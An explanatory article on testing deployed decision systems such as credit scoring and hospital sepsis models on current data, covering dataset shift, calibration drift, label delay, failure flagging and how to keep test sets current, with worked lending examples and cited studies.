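# Testing AI systems on current data and flagging their failures in use

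## What does it mean to test an AI system on current data and to flag its failures?

A decision system is software whose output makes or informs a decision about a person, a case or an operation. Examples include software that calculates credit scores for a bank and software that alerts ward staff to a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers build most such systems from records of past cases, but conditions change after the records end. Wages rise, hospitals buy new scanners, or a new disease appears. Testing a system on current data means measuring its performance on recent cases whose true outcomes are known. Flagging a failure means recording a sign that the system may be going wrong so that someone can act on it. The sign may come from a statistical monitor or from a person who noticed something odd.

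### From training to use

A developer starts with past cases, each with inputs (such as income, age or blood pressure) and a verified outcome, called the ground truth. Training adjusts the software's internal settings until its outputs closely match those outcomes. Software can match its training cases by fitting chance patterns in them, so the developer measures performance on cases held back from training, called the test set. Someone with authority compares the result with the organisation's standard, approves the system and connects it to live data. The provider, which develops or sells the system, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which uses it.

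*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) lists the three usual sources of test cases: cases held out from the same data as the training set, cases from a later period in the same organisation (an out-of-time test), and cases from another institution. All three use past data. In Kopanitsa's small study of four clinical systems in routine use, none kept the performance it had shown at validation.

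### An invented lender and five measures

In an invented example, a lender grants 1,000 loans a month and scores each one for its risk of default. Five per cent of the loans default, and the lender learns which ones six months after scoring them. Nobody can check the scores during this wait, which is called the label delay. At any moment, about 6,000 loans have scores that can't yet be checked, and about 300 of those loans will default.

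The lender sends every loan with a predicted risk of 10% or more to an analyst for review. (Assume, for simplicity, that the review does not change who defaults.) Once the outcomes are in, one month's loans look like this:

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or more: review | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Predicted risk below 10%: no review | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

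Sensitivity is the share of defaults the system catches, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of good loans it leaves alone, 880 of 950, or about 93%. Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of reviewed loans that default, 30 of 100, or 30%.

Unlike those three measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on where the lender puts its threshold. Pairing each of the 50 defaulters with each of the 950 borrowers who repaid gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUROC is the proportion in which the defaulter has the higher score. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 8 in 100 of the loans scored at about 8% should default.

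A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues interpret a 10% threshold as a willingness to accept up to nine false positives for each true positive. For the lender, that means accepting up to nine needless reviews for each review of a loan that would default. If the probabilities are wrong, the threshold no longer reflects that choice.

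### Why a score belongs to one period and one population

An AI system's test results depend on where and when it was tested, not only on the software. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single external test "only a snapshot", because patient populations and measurement procedures vary from place to place and change over time.

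An AI system's performance can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Although each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. The required threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that relied on another's test report and used the same threshold would have received a very different set of alerts from what it expected.

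### Three forms of dataset shift

What varies between hospitals also varies between years in the same hospital, or the same bank. The general name for this is dataset shift. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of the two, P(x, y). That distribution factors in two ways:

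P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

The three standard forms correspond to changes in different factors.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the risk for any given input stays the same. For example, when a city hospital takes over a group of rural practices, its mix of patients changes, but a patient of a given age and condition is at the same risk as before. According to *Shift Happens*, such a change is sure to be harmless only if the classifier is already the best possible one. An ordinary classifier can get worse, for instance because the new patients belong to a group that was rare in training.

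Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y), while the cases with that outcome look the same as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu, which more people have in winter, with the same symptoms. Suppose the lender's default rate doubles to 10% in this way. Sensitivity stays at 60% because it depends only on what defaulters look like, and specificity and AUROC stay the same for similar reasons. Precision rises from 30% to about 47%, since 60 of the roughly 126 reviewed loans now default. A manager who watched only precision would think the system had improved, even though 40 defaults a month went unreviewed instead of 20.

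Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcome. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy. When tourism stops, a hotel worker with the same income and clean record as last year becomes a much worse credit risk.

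The forms overlap more than the tidy definitions suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) warns that when P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, P(y|x) may well change too. Bayes' rule shows why. Say that 40% of the lender's defaulters had missed a phone bill in the previous year, against 10% of everyone else. With a 5% default rate, the risk for a borrower who missed a bill is

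(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

With a 10% default rate, the same formula gives about 31%. The correct score for a missed phone bill has nearly doubled, even though defaulters and reliable borrowers behave as they always did. So a lender that finds its scores too low cannot conclude that defaulters' habits have changed. It may only need to adjust the probabilities to a new base rate, which is much less work than building a new model.

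### One loop

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the model was producing spurious alerts. According to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the hospital paused the model after nurses complained of over-alerting, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals in their study, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% over about six weeks. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that the hospitals had cancelled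 routine surgery and were left with sicker patients, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. The increase in alerts is well documented, but the claim that they were spurious rests on the judgement of the people who ran the system.

Nobody could have assembled a test set of pandemic patients with verified diagnoses in time to decide whether to switch the model off, but the nurses could report problems without one. The hospital could not have learned from complaints alone when the model was fit to switch back on. It would need test cases from the new conditions for that. Current test data and failure reporting therefore belong to one loop, in which people test the system, use it, monitor it, flag what looks wrong, repair it, and then add the failed case to the next test set.

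Some engineers already turn failures in use into test data. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in companies of all sizes. In an earlier version of the study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), one of them described a queue that receives every failed prediction. Three colleagues review the queue once a week, analysts collect more data of the same kind, and the result becomes a validation set for later versions of the model. Ten interviewees reported some process for turning live failures into test data. The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it is evidence that the practice is workable but only weak evidence of how common it is. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a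 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, want findings from use to feed back into testing in the same way.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example starts accepting applications through a car dealer's website. An analyst flags an application from a van driver whose listed monthly income is higher than most people's annual income. The data team finds that the website sends annual income in the field meant for monthly income, so every borrower from that source appears to earn twelve times their actual income and gets a low risk score. The team fixes the feed, rescores the loans and keeps them for the next test set, adding their outcomes once they are known.

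Without the flag, the lender would have found out from the defaults six months later. Its test set would not have helped before then, even if someone had just updated it, because a test set covers the situations its makers knew about, and this one contained no loans from that website.

If the lender keeps the flags but has no current test data, it can't tell whether its system has got worse. The system misses 20 defaults a month even when it is working properly, so any analyst can find a bad miss in any month, and a complaint about one loan proves very little. Only a comparison on recent loans shows whether the misses have risen to 40. The problem is worse for repairs. If the economy changes and the team retrains the system on the latest loans, the repaired version may well score below the broken one on the old test set, which records the old economy. An approval committee that trusts the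 old test set would then reject the repair.

### Aged, or wrong from the first day

A system that performs badly may have been weak from the start, though people tend to assume that it used to perform well. Epic's first sepsis model was weak from the start and was later affected by dataset shift during the pandemic, and commentators have confused the two problems. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. In one of the three, at Michigan, the model caught a third of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes that result to the pandemic's dataset shift, but the same article dates the hospital stays to 2018 and 2019, before the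 pandemic began.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a system has aged because the disease has become more or less common, Finlayson and colleagues suggest recalibrating it, then retraining it if that is not enough. If treatments have changed, they suggest retraining it on newer data. Sometimes the model is fine but its data supply has broken, as with the van driver. Correcting technical errors after a change in information systems can then be enough to restore performance, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

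These steps do not fix a faulty design. Wong and colleagues suspect that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it will tend to alert late, and retraining on newer records would not remove that predictor. Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. When the researchers ran both versions on the same patients, the new one did better at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

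To tell the two conditions apart, a deployer can test the system on its own cases from the first months of use and again on current ones. If only the recent result is poor, the system has aged; if both are poor, it never worked there. The provider's original test score is a weak substitute for the early result, since a test set drawn from the same source as the training data can share its flaws. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that scored 0.78 on a randomly chosen test set. When its evaluators compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model, the score fell to 0.52, which is about chance. The lender can avoid relying on the provider's test score by storing the score the system gives each borrower from the first month of use. If the outcomes show that those scores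 ranked defaulters above other borrowers barely more often than chance, another year of the same kind of data is unlikely to help.

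## How do test data go out of date, and how fast?

A test set goes out of date when a system's score on it no longer predicts how the system will perform on current cases. Its records may all still be correct, but the loans or patients they describe no longer resemble new ones. Most studies of the problem keep a system unchanged and test it on data from successive later periods. The gap between the first score and the latest shows how far wrong an organisation would be if it still relied on the first.

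### A change in the outcome rate

In the earlier example, precision rose when defaults became more common. It falls when they become rarer. Suppose a lender's system has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and 5% of borrowers default. Out of 1,000 loans, the system sends 35 of the 50 future defaulters to review, along with 95 of the 950 borrowers who will repay. Precision is 35 out of 130, or 27%. Then the economy improves and the default rate falls to 2%. The system now sends 14 of 20 defaulters and 98 of 980 good borrowers to review, and precision is 14 out of 112, or 12.5%. The analysts review almost as many loans as before and find fewer than half as many defaulters, though nobody has touched the model. The general formula is

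precision = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

A test set from the earlier years would still give 27%.

The formula also works on real figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. From these figures, the formula gives a precision of 14.6%, close to the reported 14.5%. Staff got about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became half as common and nothing else changed, they would get about twelve.

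A changed outcome rate also makes predicted probabilities inaccurate, as the missed phone bill showed, and when the rate falls, the predictions are too high. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of error in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and tested each model on admissions from the next nine years. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but all overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network.

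The researchers strongly linked the growing overprediction to changes in the rate of kidney injury. In a doctoral thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found the same pattern in models of death within 30 days of admission. The models' ranking of patients by risk stayed stable, but their overprediction grew as the death rate fell.

### New patients, new practice, new codes

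The mix of people can change along with their outcomes. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a study protocol, cites EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death soon after heart surgery, whose calibration drifted as patient demographics changed.

A hospital's patients can also change because other departments start referring different people. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) studied a Turkish university hospital where other departments send children to a psychiatrist for an opinion. Their models used the referral note and the child's age, sex and referring department to predict which of six kinds of decision the psychiatrist would record. They built the models on 447 patients from 2013–2019 and applied them unchanged to 209 patients from 2022–2025.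 By then, the mix of referring departments and the frequency of several decisions had changed substantially. For decisions about psychosocial care, the AUROC on the later patients was 0.53, barely better than chance.

The sample is small, and the study compares two services more than it follows one service over time. The records have a gap in 2017, when the hospital was short of clinicians for these consultations, and another during the pandemic. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz could not tell how much the psychiatric staff had changed between the two periods, so some of the difference may come from new doctors making different decisions about similar children.

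A change in professional practice can make a test set's ground truth unreliable, as well as its inputs. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used records from two German hospitals, one of them a specialist heart and diabetes centre. Recorded delirium at the centre rose while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise and treat it. The researchers suspected that earlier records missed many cases, and they dropped everything from before 2017. In an older test set, a patient whose delirium nobody recorded counts as a patient without delirium, so a system that correctly identified the delirium would be scored as wrong.

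Changes in diagnosis coding can have a similar effect. In the same study, the labels for sepsis and delirium came from hospital discharge diagnosis codes, while the label for kidney injury came from a fixed rule applied to laboratory values. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues checked whether kidney injury looked stable only because it was more common and had more data. They shrank the sample, then made the condition artificially rare, and calibration remained stable both times. They suspect that coding practice changed but did not test this directly.

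The available inputs had also changed. One hospital's data included no medication records until 2016, and the other's included none until 2018. Test cases from before those dates lack the medication lists that current patients' records contain.

### Changed workflow and missing inputs

Current data also have missing values, and these may matter more than changes in the patients. Kopanitsa spent 18 to 24 months following the four clinical systems mentioned earlier in one large Russian healthcare organisation. Nobody altered the models or their thresholds in that time. The table compares the systems' validation results with their results from the seventh month of use onward.

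| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC from month 7 | Calibration slope at validation | Calibration slope from month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread about as widely as real ones. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high ones tending to be too high and low ones too low. For the deterioration system, Kopanitsa also reports an intercept of −0.36. If the slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, a patient scored at 80% had a real risk of about 65%.

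In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration worsened first. After six months, their AUROCs had fallen by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. The scan-based system lost 0.03 of AUROC in the same period, so a hospital can't rely on calibration to give the earlier warning. For the diagnostic system, the confidence intervals around the two AUROCs overlap, so the fall may be mostly noise.

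Kopanitsa then looked for measurements that changed along with calibration. In the deterioration system, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late-arriving data and −0.05 for patient demographics, the last of which was indistinguishable from zero. In the other three systems, calibration was also linked much more strongly to missing inputs than to demographics. The inputs most often missing in the deterioration and sepsis systems were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the system calculated its score, and form fields that staff had not yet completed. In the scan-based system, calibration was most strongly linked to changes in which inputs were available at all.

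These are associations in four systems, and something else may have worsened both the data and the calibration. The mechanism is still plausible, and it can make a test set misleading. Suppose a laboratory starts returning results two hours later than it used to, so the system scores patients without them. If an analyst builds test cases from the completed records a month later, the cases will include those results, and the system will pass the test using information it didn't have when it scored the patients.

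### A sudden shock

The causes described so far can take years to make test data out of date, but COVID-19 changed the patient intake of 24 US hospitals within weeks. In the 2021 study of sepsis alerts discussed earlier, Wong and colleagues aligned those hospitals' records by the week of each health system's first COVID-19 case. For two months, up to and including that week, about 9% of patients had an alert each day. Over the next three weeks, the daily share rose to 11%, then 15%, then 21%.

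Part of that rise came from a 35% fall in the number of patients in the hospitals, from 10,159 to 6,634, between the third week before the first case and the third week after it. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, this alone would have raised the share to about 14%. But alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, which the fall in patients cannot explain. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied at smaller ones. These counts show that the patients and their data had changed abruptly, but not how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

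A shock can also make a model worse in ways that AUROC, the usual headline measure, doesn't show. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death in hospital after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. In the first wave, AUROC hardly changed, at least for models that used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, but the trade-off between precision and sensitivity got far worse. When an outcome is that rare, a model can rank nearly all survivors correctly and still produce many more false alarms than correct warnings. The data came from one hospital with relatively few patients in the first wave, so the pattern is more trustworthy than its exact size.

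### People who adapt to the system

People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. If borrowers learn that a missed phone bill lowers their credit score, some will pay the phone company first and leave the electricity bill unpaid. Paying the phone bill on time is then weaker evidence that a borrower will repay a loan, and the lender's old test set has no borrowers who behave this way.

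Good measurements of this effect are scarce. The protocol *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* concerns T-MACS, a diagnostic model for emergency patients, and argues that using such a model changes both the mix of patients and the relation between inputs and outcome. Doctors who act on a warning may also prevent the outcome it predicted. The protocol's argument is reasonable, but it does not measure how much performance T-MACS itself has lost this way.

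Kopanitsa found that changes in how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had almost no association with calibration in the two systems that recorded this behaviour. This is a small piece of evidence against a large effect from this kind of adaptation. It doesn't cover borrowers or benefit claimants, who have more reason than a nurse to try to change their score.

### What the long studies found

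*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, summarises several studies of hospital records. One study tracked four models that predict death in hospital over two and a half years, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training, then needed retraining as their performance gradually declined. Another study followed five models that predict risk in UK heart surgery, using data from 2012 to 2019, and found strong evidence that their performance declined. In a third, clinical decision support built on older records did worse than support built on recent ones.

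The Maryland study also found that ten-fold cross-validation was a poor guide to how long a model would last. In this common procedure, the developer shuffles the cases into ten groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats until each group has been used for testing. Shuffling puts cases from every month into both training and testing, so the procedure doesn't show how the model performs on cases that come after its training data. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* compared shuffled testing with testing on later cases for predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients. A model trained on cases up to October and tested on November and December did measurably worse than the shuffled test had suggested, so in this case the shuffled result was too optimistic within two months.

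*AI Gone Astray* (2022) reports the largest fall. It used MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, to imitate commercial sepsis models. A neural network built on the inputs of Epic's model fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, close to chance. The network was a replica, not Epic's own software. Only some of the models declined, and the paper presents this one as the most notable case.

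Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to study ageing more systematically. They combined four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and ran about 20,000 simulated deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each deployment, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and divided its later mean squared error by its error at the start. They report degradation in 91% of the pairs.

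The 91% figure does not apply to AI systems in general, because the researchers chose datasets with several years of complete records and no abrupt changes, and kept only model-dataset pairs that predicted well at the start. They do not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation. None of the models made decisions about borrowers or diagnosed patients.

The differences between models are more informative than the 91% figure. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a property of models, and that changes in the data can trigger it but not fully explain it. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because they screened the datasets for abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and the relation between inputs and outcome can change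 while that quantity stays steady. Their results do show that two models can age very differently on identical data, so a change in the data is not enough to predict how much a given model will deteriorate.

They also found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the original data had no obvious seasonal pattern. For a system with such a cycle, data from last December may be a better test of how it will perform this December than data from last month.

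### Models that stayed stable

Some models' performance declines little over time by the usual measure, AUROC. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained six models, one for each of three conditions at each of two German hospitals, and tested them on later years up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly between any two years, including during the pandemic. Net benefit, which weighs the cases a model catches against its false alarms, did not change significantly either.

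At the general hospital, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. Even if every sepsis patient set off an alert, precision could not have been above 14% in 2018 or 10% in 2021. The researchers think longer patient records probably caused the increase, which began before the pandemic. At the heart centre, the rate of sepsis alerts stayed flat.

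The study also had an easier task than a ward does, because it scored patients at the end of their stay, when their records were complete. It was retrospective, and most of its authors work for Dedalus HealthCare, which develops such models. These limits don't overturn the finding that ranking stayed stable for three or four years, but a nurse at the general hospital would have noticed a change in the sepsis model.

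*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* tested a model that predicts death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis, using US cancer records of patients from a later period. The model reached an AUROC of 0.84 and stayed calibrated without adjustment, although treatment delays and changes in surgical practice had persisted after the pandemic's early phase. It used only information available at diagnosis, which may have protected it from changes in what happened to patients afterwards.

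### Is there a general rate of decay?

The evidence does not support a single rate at which test data go out of date. In *AI Gone Astray*, AUROC fell by an average of about 0.02 a year. At that rate, the kidney-injury models of Davis and colleagues should have lost about 0.18 over nine years, but their AUROC held steady. Kopanitsa's scan-based system lost 0.07 in less than two years, while a diagnostic system in the same organisation lost at most 0.02. The rate also depends on the measure, since the calibration of the kidney-injury models did get worse.

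The type of model doesn't reliably predict how well it will age, either. Davis found that regression models drifted more than random forests and neural networks, and recommended checking them more often. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions that found the opposite. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

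An average rate of decline would be a poor basis for a testing schedule, even if someone could calculate it. A system that performs steadily for a year and then fails within three weeks can have the same yearly average as one that declines slowly, but an annual test could miss the failure for months. Davis and colleagues therefore want updates to respond to periods of rapid drift rather than just follow a yearly or twice-yearly timetable.

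An organisation can use its existing records to estimate how its system is likely to age. The lender could train a copy of its model on one year of past loans, test it on loans made three, six and twelve months later, and repeat this from many starting dates, as Vela and colleagues did. If performance usually holds for nine months and then falls, a two-year-old test set is too old for that lender. The estimate covers only the kinds of change found in the records, so a lender whose records begin after the last recession couldn't use them to estimate how its model would perform in the next one.

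## How is a test set kept current without losing its value as a yardstick?

As test data age, an organisation has to replace old cases with new ones, and each replacement makes the next score harder to compare with the last. If a lender's system catches 70% of defaults on last year's loans and 64% on this year's, the system may have got worse, the loans may have become harder to judge, or the team may have picked or labelled them differently. Much of the work of keeping a test set current is making it possible to tell these explanations apart.

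### What "current" means

Currentness is one of fifteen characteristics in a data-quality model from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2008), which reconfirmed the model in 2025. Data are current if they have "attributes that are of the right age in a specific context of use", as quoted in *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025). That survey adds that checking currentness typically requires a reference date. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a standard on data quality for machine learning, also covers currentness and lists outdated data among the problems that can harm results.

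The definition leaves "the right age" to the user. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) turned 20 of the standards' measures into software. They say that organisations hardly use the measures because the standards don't explain how to carry them out. Most of the measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. An expert has to supply the requirement for the currentness of a record. Suppose the lender decides that loans more than 12 months old are too old to test on. If 5,200 of its 6,500 test loans are younger than that, 80% of the set is current. The hard part is justifying the 12 months, because the lender needs an estimate of how its own models age.

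The standards define timeliness separately, as how soon data become available after the event they describe. The lender's six-month label delay is a problem of timeliness, not currentness.

### Building an out-of-time test

The team first picks a date, trains on cases from before it and tests on cases from after it. Splitting the cases at random instead can make a model look better than it is, as the COVID-19 blood-test study showed. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *dashi*, a paper on a software library for studying dataset shift. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists splitting by date among the tests a developer may run.

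Güneysu and Benk Ayaz ran both kinds of test on their psychiatric referrals. They scored the models with AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and sensitivity across all thresholds. Across the six kinds of decision, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 on the shuffled test and from 0.14 to 0.66 on later patients. They caution against comparing the two directly, partly because AUPRC depends on how common an outcome is and several outcomes had changed in frequency.

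Next, the team leaves a gap between the training cases and the test cases. Suppose the lender tests on loans made from 1 July, when it knows the outcomes only of loans made up to the end of the previous December. If it trains on loans made up to 30 June, the training data include outcomes that nobody knew until the following December. If unemployment jumped in the autumn, those outcomes would already reflect it, and the model would pass the test using information that was unavailable on 1 July. The gap should therefore be at least as long as the label delay, which is six months here.

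Information can leak in other ways that a gap doesn't prevent. A borrower with two loans may appear on both sides of the split, or a developer may calculate an input, such as the default rate in each postcode, from the whole dataset. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz took several precautions of this kind. They derived the models' vocabulary and word weights from training records only, and in the shuffled test they kept identical referral notes on the same side. They left out the psychiatrist's written reply, because their outcome labels came from it, and they fixed the decision thresholds before looking at the later patients. (With language models, the test questions themselves may be in the training text.)

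The team then takes all recent cases or a random sample of them. A sample from a few months can miss part of the year, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend balancing the seasons and reporting performance for each. In their study of 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, the dispatchers' notes alone were enough to separate warm months from cold ones.

### Labels, gaps and retired cases

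Every test case needs a verified outcome, and somebody has to check a sample of those outcomes. When the outcome is rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort the results. In a month with 50 defaults and 950 repaid loans, the system with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% would catch 35 of the defaults. If a clerk recorded ten of the repaid loans as defaults, the system would send about one of those ten to review. It would then appear to catch 36 defaults out of 60, and its measured sensitivity would fall from 70% to 60%. A larger test set won't help if the clerk keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

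An audit can be fairly simple. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz checked the ratings for the first 900 records they had screened and revised 242 of the 5,400 ratings, or 4.5%. A second psychiatrist also rated 150 randomly chosen cases without seeing the first psychiatrist's scores, the referral notes or the models' predictions. Plots can also reveal bad labels. Fernández-Narro and colleagues simulated 96,000 pregnancies with two years of inconsistent diagnosis coding, and their plots showed many women labelled as diabetic who had low fasting blood sugar. The lender could look for "defaults" whose accounts show every payment on time.

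The team also has to count its cases from each group and each source. In another case study, on COVID-19 records from Mexico, Fernández-Narro and colleagues left some types of health institution out of the performance comparison because these had too few patients or nearly all their patients had the same outcome. This is statistically reasonable, but a deployer that does the same has no evidence of how the system performs at those institutions and should say so beside the overall score.

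Failures that staff flag need to be kept on a list separate from the test set. If a test set contains 300 loan defaults and the system catches 210 of them, its sensitivity is 70%. Adding 30 flagged misses lowers that figure to 64%, though the system hasn't changed, because the team chose those cases for being failures. The flagged cases are useful for checking that a repair worked, but they can't serve as a sample of ordinary loans.

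The opposite mistake inflates the system's score. If a developer looks through the 90 misses and deletes 20 as unrepresentative, sensitivity rises to 75%. The rule for retiring cases should therefore be written down before anyone sees the results, and it should not depend on how the system scored a case. A workable rule might retire a loan when it passes the age limit, when the lender changes its definition of default, or when an audit finds that nobody can verify the outcome.

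The team archives retired cases. It gives each edition of the test set a version number and a short record of its dates, sources, sampling method, definition of the outcome and audit results, and it reports the version with every score. If someone later corrects a label, the corrected set becomes a new version and the old one stays unchanged, so the team can still reproduce earlier scores.

### Freshness against precision

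A score on a few recent cases is mostly noise. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For a sensitivity of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323. Only defaults count towards this number, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the loans that borrowers repaid. At 50 defaults a month, the lender needs six and a half months of loans. It also has to wait six months for the last outcomes, so by the time it has its answer, the oldest loans in the test set are over a year old.

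Using one month of loans would make the test fresher but widen the margin to about 13 points, so the true value behind a measured 70% could be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many defaults, or almost 26 months of loans. A test set covering that long a period would average over the changes it should detect.

The lender needs more months of loans when defaults are rarer. If the default rate falls to 2%, the lender has 20 defaults a month and needs 16 months of loans for the same 5-point margin. Subgroups can take even longer. If self-employed borrowers account for five of the 50 monthly defaults, a 5-point margin for them alone takes more than five years of loans, and a 10-point margin takes about 16 months. The lender may have to use a longer period for this group than for borrowers as a whole, and to disclose this.

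Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. With 950 repaid loans a month and a specificity of 90%, one month of data gives a margin of error of about 2 points. The lender can therefore report specificity monthly and sensitivity over a longer period, which is better than using the same period for both.

### Which months to include

Suppose sensitivity suddenly drops from 70% to 50% and stays there. The table compares the readings from four ways of choosing test cases, ignoring chance variation. The fixed window is a half-year that begins on the day of the drop. In practice, every reading would arrive six months later, when the outcomes are known.

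| Test cases | Margin at 70% | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month only | ±12.7 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed half-year | ±5.2 points | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Rolling six months | ±5.2 points | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| Last 12 months, weight halving every three months | ±4.6 points | 66% | 59% | 54% |

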